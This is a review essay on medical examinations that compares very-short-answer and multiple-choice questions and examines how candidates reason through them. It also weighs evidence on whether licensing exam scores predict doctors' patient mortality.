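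*Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions* (Sam, Hameed and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of 15 questions given to 266 medical students at Imperial College London. The students first typed answers of one to three words, then answered the same questions with a list of options. They could not go back to change what they had typed. On every question, more students answered correctly when they had the options.

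One question concerned a patient with suspected diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids called ketones build up in the blood. Only 42 students proposed testing for ketones, and another 165 chose the test when they saw it among the options. A junior doctor in an emergency department would have to think of the test without a list of options. Some of the 165 may have typed another reasonable test first, such as measuring the acidity of the blood, so the figures may exaggerate how many had not thought of ketones.

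Sam's group then ran larger studies. In Sam, Field and colleagues (2018), *Very-short-answer questions*, 299 students answered 60 questions in both formats, with the order of the formats randomised. Scores were again higher with options, but the gap was smaller among students who had seen the options first, presumably because they remembered some of the answers.

*Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions* (2019) tested 1,417 volunteers who were preparing for their final examinations at 20 British medical schools. They answered 50 questions without options and then the same 50 with five options each. Their average score was 21 percentage points higher with options. When students had got a question wrong without options, they got it right with them 42.7 per cent of the time, a figure called the positive cue rate. Blind guessing would give 20 per cent. Narrowing the five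 options down to two or three and then guessing would give a rate similar to the one observed.

Nearly all of this work came from one group with long experience of writing such questions. Van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, therefore repeated the 2018 design with 375 students in Leiden and teachers who were new to the format. The students took practice examinations in one of two courses, and the gap between formats appeared in both. In one course, students averaged 72.3 per cent without options if they had already answered the questions with them, and 57.0 per cent if they had not. Students evidently learned some of the answers from the options, so giving the same person the same question twice is a risky way to compare formats.

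In *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* (2023), Mee, Pandian and colleagues at NBME took 100 items previously used in Step 2 CK and made a second version of each without options. They added both versions to an internal medicine examination that counts towards students' grades. Each student got two items with options and two different items without them, assigned at random. Students answered 80 per cent of the items correctly with options and 65 per cent without.

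| Study | Test-takers | Average without options | Average with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues (2018) | 299 British medical students | 52.4% | 69.7% |
| van Wijk and colleagues, metabolism course | 216 first-year students | 57.0% | 71.2% |
| van Wijk and colleagues, abdominal diseases course | 159 second-year students | 51.6% | 70.0% |
| Mee and colleagues | Students taking the NBME internal medicine examination | 65% | 80% |

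Not all the evidence shows that students score higher on multiple choice. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, pooled six groups of students from three studies and found no significant difference overall. In one of the studies, by Dhok and colleagues, students scored higher on the short-answer questions. Without that study, the advantage for multiple choice was large and similar across the other two. Dhok's team marked the short answers by hand and may have been lenient, but a result that depends on leaving out one study of three is fragile. The randomised NBME comparison is better evidence that students score higher on multiple choice.

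### What the gap means

Sam and colleagues take the gap as a sign that multiple choice gives a false impression of competence. Mee and colleagues think the two formats measure very similar abilities on different scales, much as a high jumper clears fewer attempts when the bar is higher.

They support this with the discrimination index, which averaged 0.18 with options and 0.19 without. The index measures how well a question separates stronger students from weaker ones, but they judged students' strength by scores on the rest of the examination, which was entirely multiple choice. The result shows that short answers reflect the ability behind multiple-choice scores about as well as multiple-choice answers do. The comparison could not reveal any further ability that producing an answer might require.

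The results for single items also don't fully fit the idea that removing the options simply made everything harder. If it had, the items should have stayed in roughly the same order of difficulty. But the correlation between an item's difficulty in the two formats was only 0.64, and 13 of the 71 items that could be scored were easier without options. Negative cueing, in which a tempting distractor draws a student away from an answer she would have given unaided, could explain those 13 items, but Mee and colleagues looked for unusually popular distractors in them and found no clear pattern.

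Three doctors read a sample of the typed answers and judged the other 29 of the original 100 items too ambiguous to mark fairly without options, so these items were dropped. For example, "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" could call for a blood test, a scan or another question to the patient. If the options are five blood tests, the candidate knows which kind of answer the examiner wants. Nearly a third of these professionally edited items therefore seem to have failed NBME's own cover-the-options test.

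One item that the doctors kept asked for the most appropriate next step in diagnosis, and the correct answer was that the patient needed no further tests. Very few students got it right without options. They may have known the medicine but assumed that the examiner wanted a test. Doctors also feel pressure to order something, and they have no list of options that includes ordering nothing. Removing the options therefore makes the question less fair as an examination item but closer to the decision a doctor faces.

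Random guessing explains little of the gap. On average, only 1 per cent of students chose the least attractive distractor, and more would have chosen it if many students had been guessing blindly. More often, students seem to have known enough to rule out some options, or to recognise an answer they couldn't recall. Such partial knowledge is useful, but it isn't enough when a patient needs someone to think of the ketone test.

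Short-answer questions also take longer. In the NBME study, students spent an average of 105 seconds on an item without options and 83 seconds on one with them. The 22-second difference is more than it takes to type a few words. In the study of 20 British schools, the 50 short-answer questions had a reliability of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for multiple choice, but Mee and colleagues calculate that if both tests had lasted equally long, the multiple-choice test would have had about 28 per cent more items and a reliability of 0.74.

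*Identifying academic success and underperformance* (2026) argues the opposite, that short-answer questions separate students so well that an examination may need fewer of them. Simulations by Mee and colleagues suggest that much of this advantage could come from short-answer questions being harder. A question that nearly everyone gets right does little to separate students, so making it harder helps, whether or not it lists answer options.

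### Longer lists, key decisions and expert panels

Examiners have also tried formats that reduce cueing, or test a different part of reasoning, without going back to essays. In an extended-matching test, several vignettes share one long list of options, often six to 25 or more. A list of 20 diagnoses might cover four patients who are all short of breath. A blind guess is then right one time in 20, and it is much harder to reach the answer by elimination. Mee and colleagues report that longer lists make questions harder and slower to answer. But the list still includes the right diagnosis, so a candidate can recognise it without being able to recall it.

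A key-feature test concentrates on the few decisions in a case that matter most or that doctors most often get wrong. For the young man with weak limbs and no reflexes, the examiner might skip the diagnosis and ask what the doctor should monitor over the next few hours. The key feature is his breathing, which may be failing. Candidates may write an answer or choose one or more from a long list. Each case takes only a few minutes, so an examination can include many, which reduces the effect of case specificity on the score.

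Hift objects that key-feature tests, like modified essays, break a case into separate steps, whereas a doctor has to take in the whole problem at once. But he leaves open whether this is a real drawback for key-feature tests, since that depends on how much weight one gives to critical decisions. In the example, a candidate could understand the whole picture and still forget to monitor the patient's breathing, which is the mistake the examiner wants to catch.

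Script concordance tests assess reasoning under uncertainty, which questions with one correct answer largely leave out. *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020) gives the example of a 45-year-old man who has had chest pain and shortness of breath for five hours. The candidate is considering a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and then learns that the man's right leg is swollen. She must rate how this changes the likelihood of an embolism, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

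A panel of experts answers the same question, and their answers become the marking scheme. Suppose seven of ten experts choose +2, two choose +1 and one chooses 0. A candidate who chooses +2 gets the full mark, one who chooses +1 gets two sevenths (0.29), and one who chooses 0 gets one seventh (0.14). Negative answers get nothing. Minority views get some credit on the grounds that experienced doctors can reasonably differ.

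The main objection is that experts may also differ because some of them are wrong. A swollen leg is a classic sign of the kind of clot that travels to the lung, so an expert who says it makes no difference has probably misread the question or made a mistake. The marking scheme still rewards candidates who agree with that expert. Lineberry and colleagues, whose criticism Wan and colleagues discuss, found that panels' answers to complex cases could vary and change over time. A candidate's score would then depend partly on who sat on the panel and when.

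Wan and colleagues asked 209 Australian medical students to write down their reasons for each answer. Of the 1,679 answers that earned full marks, all but six had reasoning that matched the experts'. This is good evidence that students rarely got full marks by luck, although only one researcher judged the matches, and the team had already removed or rewritten items on which the panel was badly split. The study can't settle the objection, because it again used the experts' reasoning as the standard.

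One of the items shows how much the panel's assumptions can matter. A 45-year-old man had had pain in his upper abdomen for three days, and antacids relieved it. The panel thought this made an endoscopy, an examination of the stomach with a camera, much less appropriate. Some students assumed the pain kept coming back, so they thought an endoscopy more appropriate. They got no marks for a sensible answer to the case as they understood it. The team later added to the item that the man had never had such pain before.

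### Could examiners drop open-ended questions?

Hift concludes that medical schools should consider phasing open-ended questions out of final written examinations. He argues that they add little to what multiple choice measures, while costing more and giving less reliable scores. He limits this recommendation to final examinations because a written answer can show a teacher where a student's thinking went wrong. He also cites two studies in which multiple-choice papers predicted graduates' later performance better than open-ended ones, though in one of them the better predictor combined both formats.

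His explanation is that a good candidate reads the vignette, works out the problem and arrives at a solution before looking for it among the options, so choosing the answer is the least important step. This may well describe a student who would have named the ketone test unprompted, but it can't describe the 165 who found it only after they saw the options.

Hift admits that cueing "may yet have a role", but says that eliminating it is essential and expects well-designed options to prevent it. The NBME results suggest that this is hard in practice. NBME's writers and editors work to remove unintended clues, yet students still scored 15 percentage points lower when the options were removed from NBME items. Ambiguity in the short-answer versions may explain part of that drop, but an ordinary medical school is unlikely to write better options than NBME does.

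Later defenders have mostly made a narrower case than Hift's. Pugh, De Champlain and Touchie argued in 2019 that multiple choice still has an important place alongside assessing doctors at work, if examiners keep improving how they write the questions. Javaeed, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Higher Ordered Thinking in Medical Education*, recommend well-built multiple-choice questions over modified essays, but they rely heavily on the first Adelaide study. Multiple choice could be better than hurried, badly written essays without being better than a short answer to the same vignette.

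The cost argument against short answers has also weakened since Hift wrote. Marking all the short answers in the study of 20 British schools took 24.5 hours of clinicians' time, or 1.25 seconds per answer. Mee and colleagues report that a scoring system based on a language model agreed with human markers 98 per cent of the time on the answers from their own study. Examiners could now use short answers in large examinations if they learn to write questions that are clear without a list of options.

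Sam and colleagues argue that students who practise on past papers learn to rule out wrong options without understanding the subject. Hift finds mixed evidence on whether the type of examination affects how students study. In a 1971 experiment by Hakstian, students who expected an essay examination did not study differently from those who expected another kind. Some other studies have found that students study more superficially for multiple-choice papers, while others have found no such link.

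Examinees see merits in both formats. In the 2018 study by Sam and colleagues, 69 per cent of students thought short-answer questions were more like real practice, and 80 per cent found them harder. When the American Board of Pathology included short-answer questions in its certification examinations, 92 per cent of the anatomic pathology candidates who answered a survey preferred multiple choice, according to *A comparison of free-response and multiple-choice questions*.

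Mee and colleagues suggest using each format where it works best. A licensing board mainly needs to separate candidates just above the pass mark from those just below it, across the whole of medicine, and a large set of multiple-choice questions does this efficiently. The board can also set the pass mark to allow for the help candidates get from seeing the options. But a pass doesn't show whether a particular candidate would think of the ketone test unprompted, so to find that out the board has to ask her without listing the options.

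## What test-takers do while answering: think-aloud and eye-tracking studies

Hift describes a good candidate as one who solves the case before looking for the answer in the list. Examination scores can't show whether candidates do this, because a student who thinks of the ketone test and a student who spots it among the options get the same mark. Researchers have therefore asked candidates to describe their thoughts while answering, or recorded where they look on the screen.

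### Asking candidates and watching their eyes

In a think-aloud study, participants say what is going through their minds, and researchers classify the kinds of thinking in the transcripts. Some participants talk while they work, which often slows them down but doesn't seem to change how they think or how accurate they are, according to *General practitioners' reasoning when considering the diagnosis heart failure*. Most researchers who study exam questions still prefer to let candidates answer first, often several questions in a row, and talk afterwards. Durning and his colleagues, for example, worried that talking would interfere with fast recognition.

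When candidates are interviewed after answering, the delay gives them time to forget what they thought or to tidy it up. Someone who guessed between two drugs may come up with a good reason only when the interviewer asks for one. *Tell Us What You Really Think*, a study of reasoning puzzles, distinguishes asking people to voice or recall their thoughts from asking them to explain or justify them. Several of the medical studies asked for explanations, which makes invented reasons more likely. Fast recognition is also hard to report, since a doctor who knew the answer at once has little to describe.

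An eye tracker is a camera that records where a person looks and when. It doesn't rely on the person's memory, and it shows reading order well. In research on language tests, *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* lists reading the options before the passage among the habits that eye-tracking is most helpful for identifying. But eye-tracking can't show what a person is thinking. A student who looks at "42 breaths a minute" may be realising that the patient's breathing muscles are failing, or may be trying to remember the normal rate.

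Both methods take a lot of work, so most of these studies have between 14 and 40 participants. The participants are usually volunteers with nothing at stake, and they may behave differently in a licensing examination.

### Starting from the patient or from the options

Yaneva and colleagues at NBME tracked the eye movements of 26 American students in their last months of medical school. Each student answered 38 questions from an NBME self-assessment in internal medicine, and 732 of the 988 answers were right. For each answer, the researchers calculated 119 measures, 115 of them about gaze, such as when the student first looked at the options. They trained a statistical model on four fifths of the answers to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and picked out the nine measures that helped most.

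When students got a question wrong, they tended to read the vignette less carefully and reach the options earlier than when they got it right. They also tended to spend longer on the options and go back and forth between them and the vignette.

The difference is fairly weak. The nine-measure model classified 77 per cent of the remaining answers correctly, compared with 75 per cent for simply predicting that every answer was right. Yaneva and colleagues put more weight on precision, the share of predictions that were correct, averaged over predictions of "right" and "wrong". The model's precision was 0.79, compared with 0.56 for predicting that every answer was right, because the model could identify some of the wrong answers.

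Reading the vignette first is consistent with the claim that these questions measure clinical reasoning, but it doesn't prove it. A student who does this may be forming a hypothesis about the patient or only looking for a familiar keyword.

The results also don't show that starting with the options causes mistakes, because students who don't recognise the illness have a good reason to look at the options for help and would probably have done badly anyway.

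A much larger German study also suggests that students mostly start from the patient, but it has serious weaknesses. In *Visualizing cognitive processes in medical education*, Klutmann, Dietzsch and colleagues added research questions to two real family medicine examinations at Saarland University. After each multiple-choice question, 210 fifth-year students explained in typed answers how they had reached their choice. Coders looked for forward reasoning, which starts from the patient's findings, and backward reasoning, which starts from the options. On a question about appendicitis, they coded as forward one student's explanation that the patient would need surgery soon and so should fast, and as backward another's that none of the other answers would have been appropriate.

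On average, the coders found clinical reasoning in 87 per cent of the answers, and forward reasoning was more common than backward. But they counted remembering a fact as a fast kind of forward reasoning, and the question with the highest share of forward reasoning (98.9 per cent) was a factual one. They also classified reasoning as forward or backward only if it was correct, which leaves out students who reasoned badly. The example in their coding guide seems to be the wrong way round, since it labels the step from high blood sugar to diabetes as backward. Students who have to explain their answers in an examination also have a reason to make their thinking sound like a doctor's.

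### How candidates use the options

Interviews show more about what people do once they reach the options. For *Exploring examinee behaviours as validity evidence for multiple-choice question examinations*, Surry, Torre and Durning interviewed three medical students, five residents and six senior doctors. Each answered 15 timed questions in blocks of five and described their thinking after each block. They recognised patterns and compared diagnoses, as doctors do in practice, but they also used test-taking tricks that would not help with a patient.

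Surry, Torre and colleagues (2018), in *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors*, give examples from sessions with the same design. One participant rejected a type of dementia partly because "I had already used that answer" for another question. Another narrowed the list to two options and called this "test taking". The format also kept participants from doing things good doctors do. One had not treated Paget's disease, a bone disorder, for about ten years, and said that in practice they would have looked up the current treatment.

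The researchers searched the transcripts for biases, gaps in knowledge and signs of guessing or emotion. They found at least one in each of the 64 wrong answers and in 98 of the 146 right ones. Many of these flaws may have been harmless. For example, a participant could misunderstand one drug but know enough about the others to rule them out. That is enough for a mark in the examination, but the misunderstanding could matter with a patient who needs that drug.

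Right answers can hide faulty reasoning in other formats too. Wan and colleagues describe a study by Power and colleagues in which trainee paediatricians wrote down their reasoning on six script concordance cases. Some gave good answers for bad reasons, and others did the reverse.

Sam, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking differently*, compared how students think with and without answer options. They interviewed 21 final-year students from five British medical schools, who answered eight very-short-answer questions and then eight multiple-choice ones. The researchers had planned to use some of the same questions in both formats, but the students remembered them too well, so the comparison uses four pairs of similar questions, with 84 answers in each format.

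Students used the options in 77 per cent of their multiple-choice answers. One student was unsure of the diagnosis until they saw "this lovely option of serum electrophoresis", a blood test that helps to detect multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. The option gave the student both the diagnosis and the test. Another student, from the high-scoring group, became more confident that a patient had gout because the list of options, which a doctor in a clinic wouldn't have, didn't include antibiotics or anything else for an infected joint.

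Without options, students more often picked out the key features of the case (38 per cent of answers, compared with 23 per cent with options) and relied less on buzzwords (17 per cent, compared with 33 per cent). They also more often said they were unsure of the answer. But analytic reasoning overall differed only slightly between the formats. Options could also mislead students. When asked for a drug to treat ulcerative colitis, four of the eight students without options answered correctly, but none of the 13 with options did.

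Eye-tracking also suggests that students work harder on the vignette when they have no answer options. Queiroz, Specian Junior and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of cognitive workload between very short answer questions and multiple-choice questions*, gave 34 final-year students in Brazil questions, half with options and half without. Each question came in both formats, so the researchers could compare how different students handled the same case. Without options, students' eyes rested on the important parts of the vignette an average of 85 times, compared with 65 times with options, and returned to those parts more often.

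Queiroz and colleagues plausibly interpret the extra looks as mental effort, but students without a list of options also have fewer other things to look at. The students scored about the same in both formats (51 per cent without options and 47 per cent with them), whereas most earlier studies found clearly higher scores on multiple choice.

The content of a question also affects how much people look at it. Specian, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the response process validity of clinical vignette-type multiple choice questions*, tracked the eye movements of 14 fourth-year students on 40 multiple-choice questions. Their measure of workload, based on similar counts, averaged about 122 for questions that required students to combine a lot of knowledge and 52 for simpler ones. Question writers can apparently make candidates work harder on a case while keeping the answer options,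 although complex vignettes may also have more to look at, which would raise the count whether or not students thought harder.

### Recognition and deliberation

Two candidates who both ignore the options can still reason differently. Coderre, Harasym and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of two multiple-choice question formats on the problem-solving strategies*, used a question about a 35-year-old woman with a year of watery diarrhoea. Her stools are hard to flush, she has lost 7 kg and she is iron deficient. The options are coeliac disease, Crohn's colitis, a rectal growth, pancreatic insufficiency and bacterial overgrowth in the bowel.

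Coderre and colleagues distinguish three diagnostic strategies. A specialist may use pattern recognition and identify coeliac disease at once. Another doctor may use scheme-inductive reasoning, which follows a scheme, or mental map, of the possible causes. She narrows them down by deciding that the trouble is in the small bowel rather than the large, then that the patient is failing to absorb fat. A third may use hypothetico-deductive reasoning and check each listed diagnosis against the findings.

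In one study, 20 gastroenterologists and 20 final-year students answered eight questions, four with five options and four with a longer list of options. After answering all eight, participants explained their thinking to two judges, who decided which strategy each had mainly used.

| Main strategy | Gastroenterologists (160 answers) | Students (160 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | 84 | 37 |
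| Following a scheme | 66 | 54 |
| Checking diagnoses one by one | 10 | 69 |

The specialists used recognition or a scheme in 150 of their 160 answers, and the students in 91. The ratio of the odds is:

(150 ÷ 10) / (91 ÷ 69) ≈ 11

Coderre and colleagues' results imply that the specialists' odds were about 15 times the students', after allowing for the topic and format of the question, rather than about three times, as the paper states. Its column of odds ratios includes negative numbers. Odds ratios can't be negative, so the column must contain logarithms, and the 2.69 listed there converts to an odds ratio of about 15.

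The length of the list made little difference. Students used recognition or a scheme in 43 of 80 answers with five options and 48 of 80 with the longer list. Having any list may matter more. Sam and colleagues cite a study in which residents reasoned from the findings more often on short-answer questions, and tested possible diagnoses more often when they had a long list.

Coderre and colleagues conclude that well-written multiple-choice questions can test higher-order reasoning, but this depends on how they define it. They count recognition and schemes as higher-order because experts use them, and they give the lowest score to checking diagnoses one by one. Someone using Bloom's taxonomy could reverse that order, because recognising an illness resembles remembering, while weighing five diagnoses against the findings is a form of analysis. Ruling out alternatives isn't necessarily a sign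 of weakness, since Sam and colleagues report that Heist and colleagues found in 2014 that low-performing trainees did it less often than high-performing ones. The study by Coderre and colleagues is better evidence that specialists and students approach the same questions differently, although the judges interviewed them in person and could probably tell the specialists from the students.

Durning and colleagues studied whether these ways of thinking were associated with correct answers. They gave 22 specialists in internal medicine 32 diagnostic questions, half from Step 2 CK and half from an examination that specialists take to keep their certification. The doctors had up to a minute to read each vignette without seeing the options, then seven seconds to choose one, so they had little chance to work backwards from the options. Afterwards they described their thinking. The researchers chose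 18 of the questions because fewer than one in five candidates nationally had answered them correctly, and the doctors averaged 13.55 correct answers out of 32.

Durning and colleagues report that pattern recognition was right around 60 per cent of the time, a mixture of recognition and analysis 50 per cent, and analysis alone 30 to 35 per cent. These figures seem to treat right and wrong answers as equally common, although the doctors got more questions wrong than right. Recognition accounted for 56 per cent of an average doctor's 13.55 right answers, or about 7.6, and 33 per cent of the 18.45 wrong ones, or about 6.1. It was therefore right in 7.6 of 13.7 cases, or 55 per cent. The same calculation gives these figures:

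| How the doctor reached the answer | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | 69% | 41% | 55% |
| Recognition and analysis | 58% | 33% | 43% |
| Analysis alone | 43% | 19% | 24% |
| Guessing | 23% | 7% | 15% |

Recognition still comes out ahead, though on hard questions it was wrong more often than right.

Doctors have little need to deliberate when they recognise an illness, but have to when they don't, so a link between deliberation and wrong answers doesn't mean they would do better if they deliberated less. *Influence of perceived difficulty of cases on physicians' diagnostic reasoning* (2008) notes that doctors frequently switch from recognition to reflection while diagnosing. Comparing only the hard questions doesn't solve this problem, because a question that is hard for most candidates may be easy for a doctor who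 saw a similar patient last week.

The doctors who relied most on recognition did not score highest, as they should have if recognition itself produced right answers. The correlation between how often a doctor used recognition and how many questions they got right was −0.24, which could easily be chance in a group of 22. The correlation for mixing recognition with analysis was 0.43, which was also not statistically significant.

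### Why recognition belongs to reasoning

Durning and colleagues compare diagnosis with reading. A beginner works out each letter, while a practised reader recognises whole words without effort and can concentrate on a difficult argument. Similarly, a neurologist can recognise rapid, symmetrical weakness with lost reflexes as a single familiar pattern and concentrate on whether anything about the patient doesn't fit. A student has to keep each finding in mind separately. Recognition helps the expert reason by grouping findings together, and the doctors described using both recognition and deliberate reasoning in about three in ten answers.

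The criticism that multiple choice only tests recognition is weaker than it sounds. Researchers also disagree about how to judge the same behaviour. One participant in the 2018 study by Surry and colleagues read that a patient had cogwheeling, a jerky stiffness of the limbs, and thought at once of dementia with Lewy bodies, then looked through the other options in case they had missed something. The researchers labelled this premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis too soon. Coderre and colleagues would probably have given it their top score. Of the 20 answers that Surry and colleagues labelled this way, 15 were right.

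Recognition can also be shallow. In the British interviews, a low-scoring student saw high calcium, poor kidney function and a low blood count, thought of cancer, and chose a test for prostate cancer, but the patient had myeloma. Relying on quick recognition was unsafe for this student, who had not yet learned to tell the two illnesses apart. A high-scoring student reached the right answer by going through the results one at a time and asking what could explain the kidney failure, back pain and tiredness together.

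Coderre's counts show that the approach to a single question varies with experience. All 40 participants read the same vignette about abnormal liver tests and the same five options. Of the 20 specialists, 11 recognised the illness and nine followed a scheme. Of the 20 students, four recognised it, ten followed a scheme and six checked the diagnoses one by one.

A doctor's approach may also depend on how much they have worked recently. In Durning's study, doctors who had worked more hours over the previous three days tended to use recognition less (correlation −0.48). This evidence is tentative, because a similar measure covering the previous 48 hours gave no statistically significant result.

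Durning and colleagues conclude that the percentage of candidates who get a question right reflects how many have met the problem before more than how complicated it is. This is an inference, because they did not measure which illnesses their participants had seen. If they are right, a question that most candidates get wrong may describe a simple illness that few of them have treated.

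## Whether exam scores predict doctors' later practice

A licensing board could accept some doubt about how candidates reach their answers if those who score well later take better care of patients. Researchers have checked whether they do by linking doctors' exam scores to records of their patients' outcomes years later.

In 2014, Norcini and colleagues studied doctors who had trained abroad and then practised in the United States. The patients of doctors with lower USMLE scores had higher death rates about a decade later, according to the summary in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018).

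Norcini and a different team followed this in 2024 with a larger study, which also included American graduates. It covered 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania between 2017 and 2019, all for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease). USMLE's *New Study* (2023) puts the number of doctors at more than 1,750, all family physicians or general internists. Each additional standard deviation in a doctor's average USMLE score was associated with 5.51 per cent lower odds of a patient dying in hospital.

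Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the same data with a multilevel model, which also estimates how much death rates vary between doctors and between hospitals. They kept one hospital stay per patient, which left 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. Their final model adjusted for the patient's age, race, illnesses and number of hospital stays, the doctor's sex and country of training, and how many such patients the doctor and the hospital treated. The odds ratio for death was 0.94 per standard deviation of USMLE score (95 per cent confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99).

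### How large the difference is

An odds ratio of 0.94 sounds like six deaths avoided in every hundred patients, but most of these patients were going to survive anyway. In the reanalysis, 2.66 per cent died. The odds of dying are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, so the calculation runs:

odds for an average doctor = 0.0266 / 0.9734 ≈ 0.0273

odds for a doctor one standard deviation higher = 0.0273 × 0.94 ≈ 0.0257

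risk for that doctor's patients = 0.0257 / 1.0257 ≈ 0.0250

The risk falls from 2.66 to 2.50 per cent, a drop of about 0.16 percentage points. If the higher score were the cause, that would mean about one fewer death for every 640 patients. The confidence interval runs from one fewer death per 350 patients to one per nearly 4,000.

Even 0.16 is slightly too high for a single hospital stay. Abulela and colleagues kept the final stay of every patient who died but only one randomly chosen stay for each patient who survived. Leaving out the other stays, which all ended in survival, raises the death rate.

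In the model, an increase of one standard deviation in a doctor's exam score lowered a patient's odds of dying by about as much as being a little over a year younger. A difference of one death in 640 still matters to a health system with millions of admissions, but it is close to nothing for a patient choosing between two doctors.

About 5 per cent of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying was between doctors and 12 per cent was between hospitals. The rest came from differences among patients and from chance. Exam scores explain less than 3 per cent of the variation between doctors. On the model's scale, the variance between doctors was 0.19, and exam scores, with an unadjusted coefficient of −0.07, account for about 0.005 (0.07²) of that 0.19.

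### Objections to the Pennsylvania studies

In The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, the doctor and blogger Bryan Carmody raised nine objections to the 2024 study. His first was that its authors had ties to NBME, which co-owns the examination, and that candidates' registration fees paid for the research. He worries that researchers make many defensible choices during an analysis and may unknowingly favour the ones that suit them, though he doesn't allege misconduct. He cites an experiment in which 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Outsiders can't check how other choices would have affected the USMLE result because they have no access to the scores.

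The 2025 reanalysis answers part of this. It got nearly the same result with a different kind of model. It also reported the unadjusted figure, which Carmody had noted was missing from the 2024 paper. The adjustments made little difference, since the odds ratio was about 0.93 with the exam score alone and 0.94 in the final model. But the reanalysis also came from NBME researchers, two of whom had worked on the 2024 paper, and the data are still closed.

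Carmody's biggest objection is that no single doctor determines whether a patient lives. A stroke patient's care involves an emergency doctor, a neurologist, a radiologist, several shifts of nurses and a doctor covering the night, but the records credit the outcome to one attending physician. If this misattribution were random, it would make the link between scores and deaths look weaker than it is. It could create a false link only if high scorers tended to work with better colleagues.

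Exam scores may well predict doctors' later practice. Residency programmes have used USMLE scores to choose among applicants, so a high scorer is more likely to train at a strong hospital and get a good job afterwards. Carmody calls this the Matthew effect, in which a small early advantage brings larger ones later. He suspects that a doctor's college chemistry grades, or the average income where the doctor was born, would predict patients' deaths as well as USMLE scores do.

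Abulela and colleagues can't rule this out. Their model gives each hospital its own death rate, but the estimate for exam scores still comes partly from comparisons between doctors at different hospitals. They had no information on staffing levels, nurses' qualifications, doctors' years in practice or whether a hospital was a teaching hospital.

Some other results also suggest that the adjustments missed something. Patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17 per cent lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, about the same difference as that associated with three standard deviations of exam score. In the 2024 paper, as Carmody reports it, female doctors' patients had much lower odds of dying than male doctors' patients. The reanalysis used the same data but lists women as the comparison group and gives an odds ratio of 0.87 for men, which, read literally, is the opposite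 result. A labelling error is the most likely explanation, but outsiders can't confirm it because the data are closed.

The reanalysis also keeps two exclusions that Carmody criticised. The 2024 team left out patients who were transferred between hospitals, although small hospitals often transfer their sickest patients. They also left out doctors who called themselves hospitalists, whose whole job is caring for hospital patients.

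### New hospitalists and their supervisors' ratings

A national study of hospitalists fills that gap and accounts better for differences between hospitals. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 hospitalists who finished training between 2016 and 2018. Their patients were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme, and had a median age of 79 and a total of 455,120 hospital stays. The exam was the multiple-choice test that the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) sets for new specialists. The analysis used hospital fixed effects, comparing doctors with others at the same hospital, so that working at a better hospital could not make high scorers look good.

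Overall, 3.5 per cent of patients died within seven days. The rate was 8.0 per cent lower for doctors in the top quarter of exam scores than for those in the bottom quarter (confidence interval 3.1 to 13.0 per cent), or about 0.28 percentage points, equivalent to one fewer death per 360 patients. Within 30 days, 8.8 per cent of patients had died, and the top quarter's rate was 3.5 per cent lower, or 0.31 points, so nearly all of the difference had appeared in the first week. Patients of high scorers were also less likely to return to hospital within seven days, though not within 30, and their doctors consulted specialists slightly more often.

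The effect is smaller than in the Pennsylvania study. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor in the top quarter scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average doctor in the bottom quarter, so an 8 per cent reduction is roughly 3 per cent per standard deviation, compared with 6 per cent in Pennsylvania. The effect may be smaller because comparing doctors within hospitals removed differences due to the hospitals themselves, although the two studies also used different exams, patients and measures of death.

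Gray and colleagues ran the same analysis on milestone ratings, the grades that residency programmes give trainees for competencies such as medical knowledge, patient care and professionalism. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings did no better than patients of doctors with low ones. Their seven-day death rate was 2.7 per cent higher, with an interval from 5.2 per cent lower to 10.6 per cent higher, so a small benefit remains possible. Ratings of medical knowledge, which are supposed to measure the same thing as the exam, did not predict patient outcomes either.

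This result is evidence against the view that watching a doctor at work must reveal more than a written test. Supervisors see trainees take histories, change their minds and talk to families, none of which the exam covers. But supervisors may hesitate to give low marks to someone they work with every day, and programmes may differ in how strictly they grade. Still, *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that doctors whom supervisors rated highly for professionalism and communication got better reviews from patients in their first year of independent work.

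The study has its own conflict of interest, since ABIM owns the exam and employs Gray. In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), co-author Bruce Landon of Harvard concludes that the exam measures knowledge that "directly translates into improved outcomes for patients". The data don't establish that the knowledge itself improves outcomes. Fixed effects control for where a doctor works now, but high scorers may still have trained at better places or may simply be more careful people.

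### When chance decides where doctors work

Testing the Matthew effect properly requires assigning doctors to hospitals at random, before their scores can bring them any advantage. Colombia does this with new medical graduates, who owe a year of public service. The government assigns them by lottery to small hospitals within the state where they apply. In *Luck of the Draw*, Posso, Tamayo and colleagues (2024) used the 2013 and 2014 lotteries, which placed 2,126 doctors in 618 hospitals, and linked the doctors' graduation exam scores to 256,806 births.

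When a lottery assigned a hospital a doctor whose exam score was one standard deviation higher, mothers there were 6.31 per cent less likely to have an unhealthy baby, meaning one that was premature, underweight or in poor condition just after birth. In a later version of the study, Tamayo and Guarín put the reduction at 9.14 per cent. Babies born in the same hospitals in the four years before the lotteries showed no such pattern, as expected if the draw was fair.

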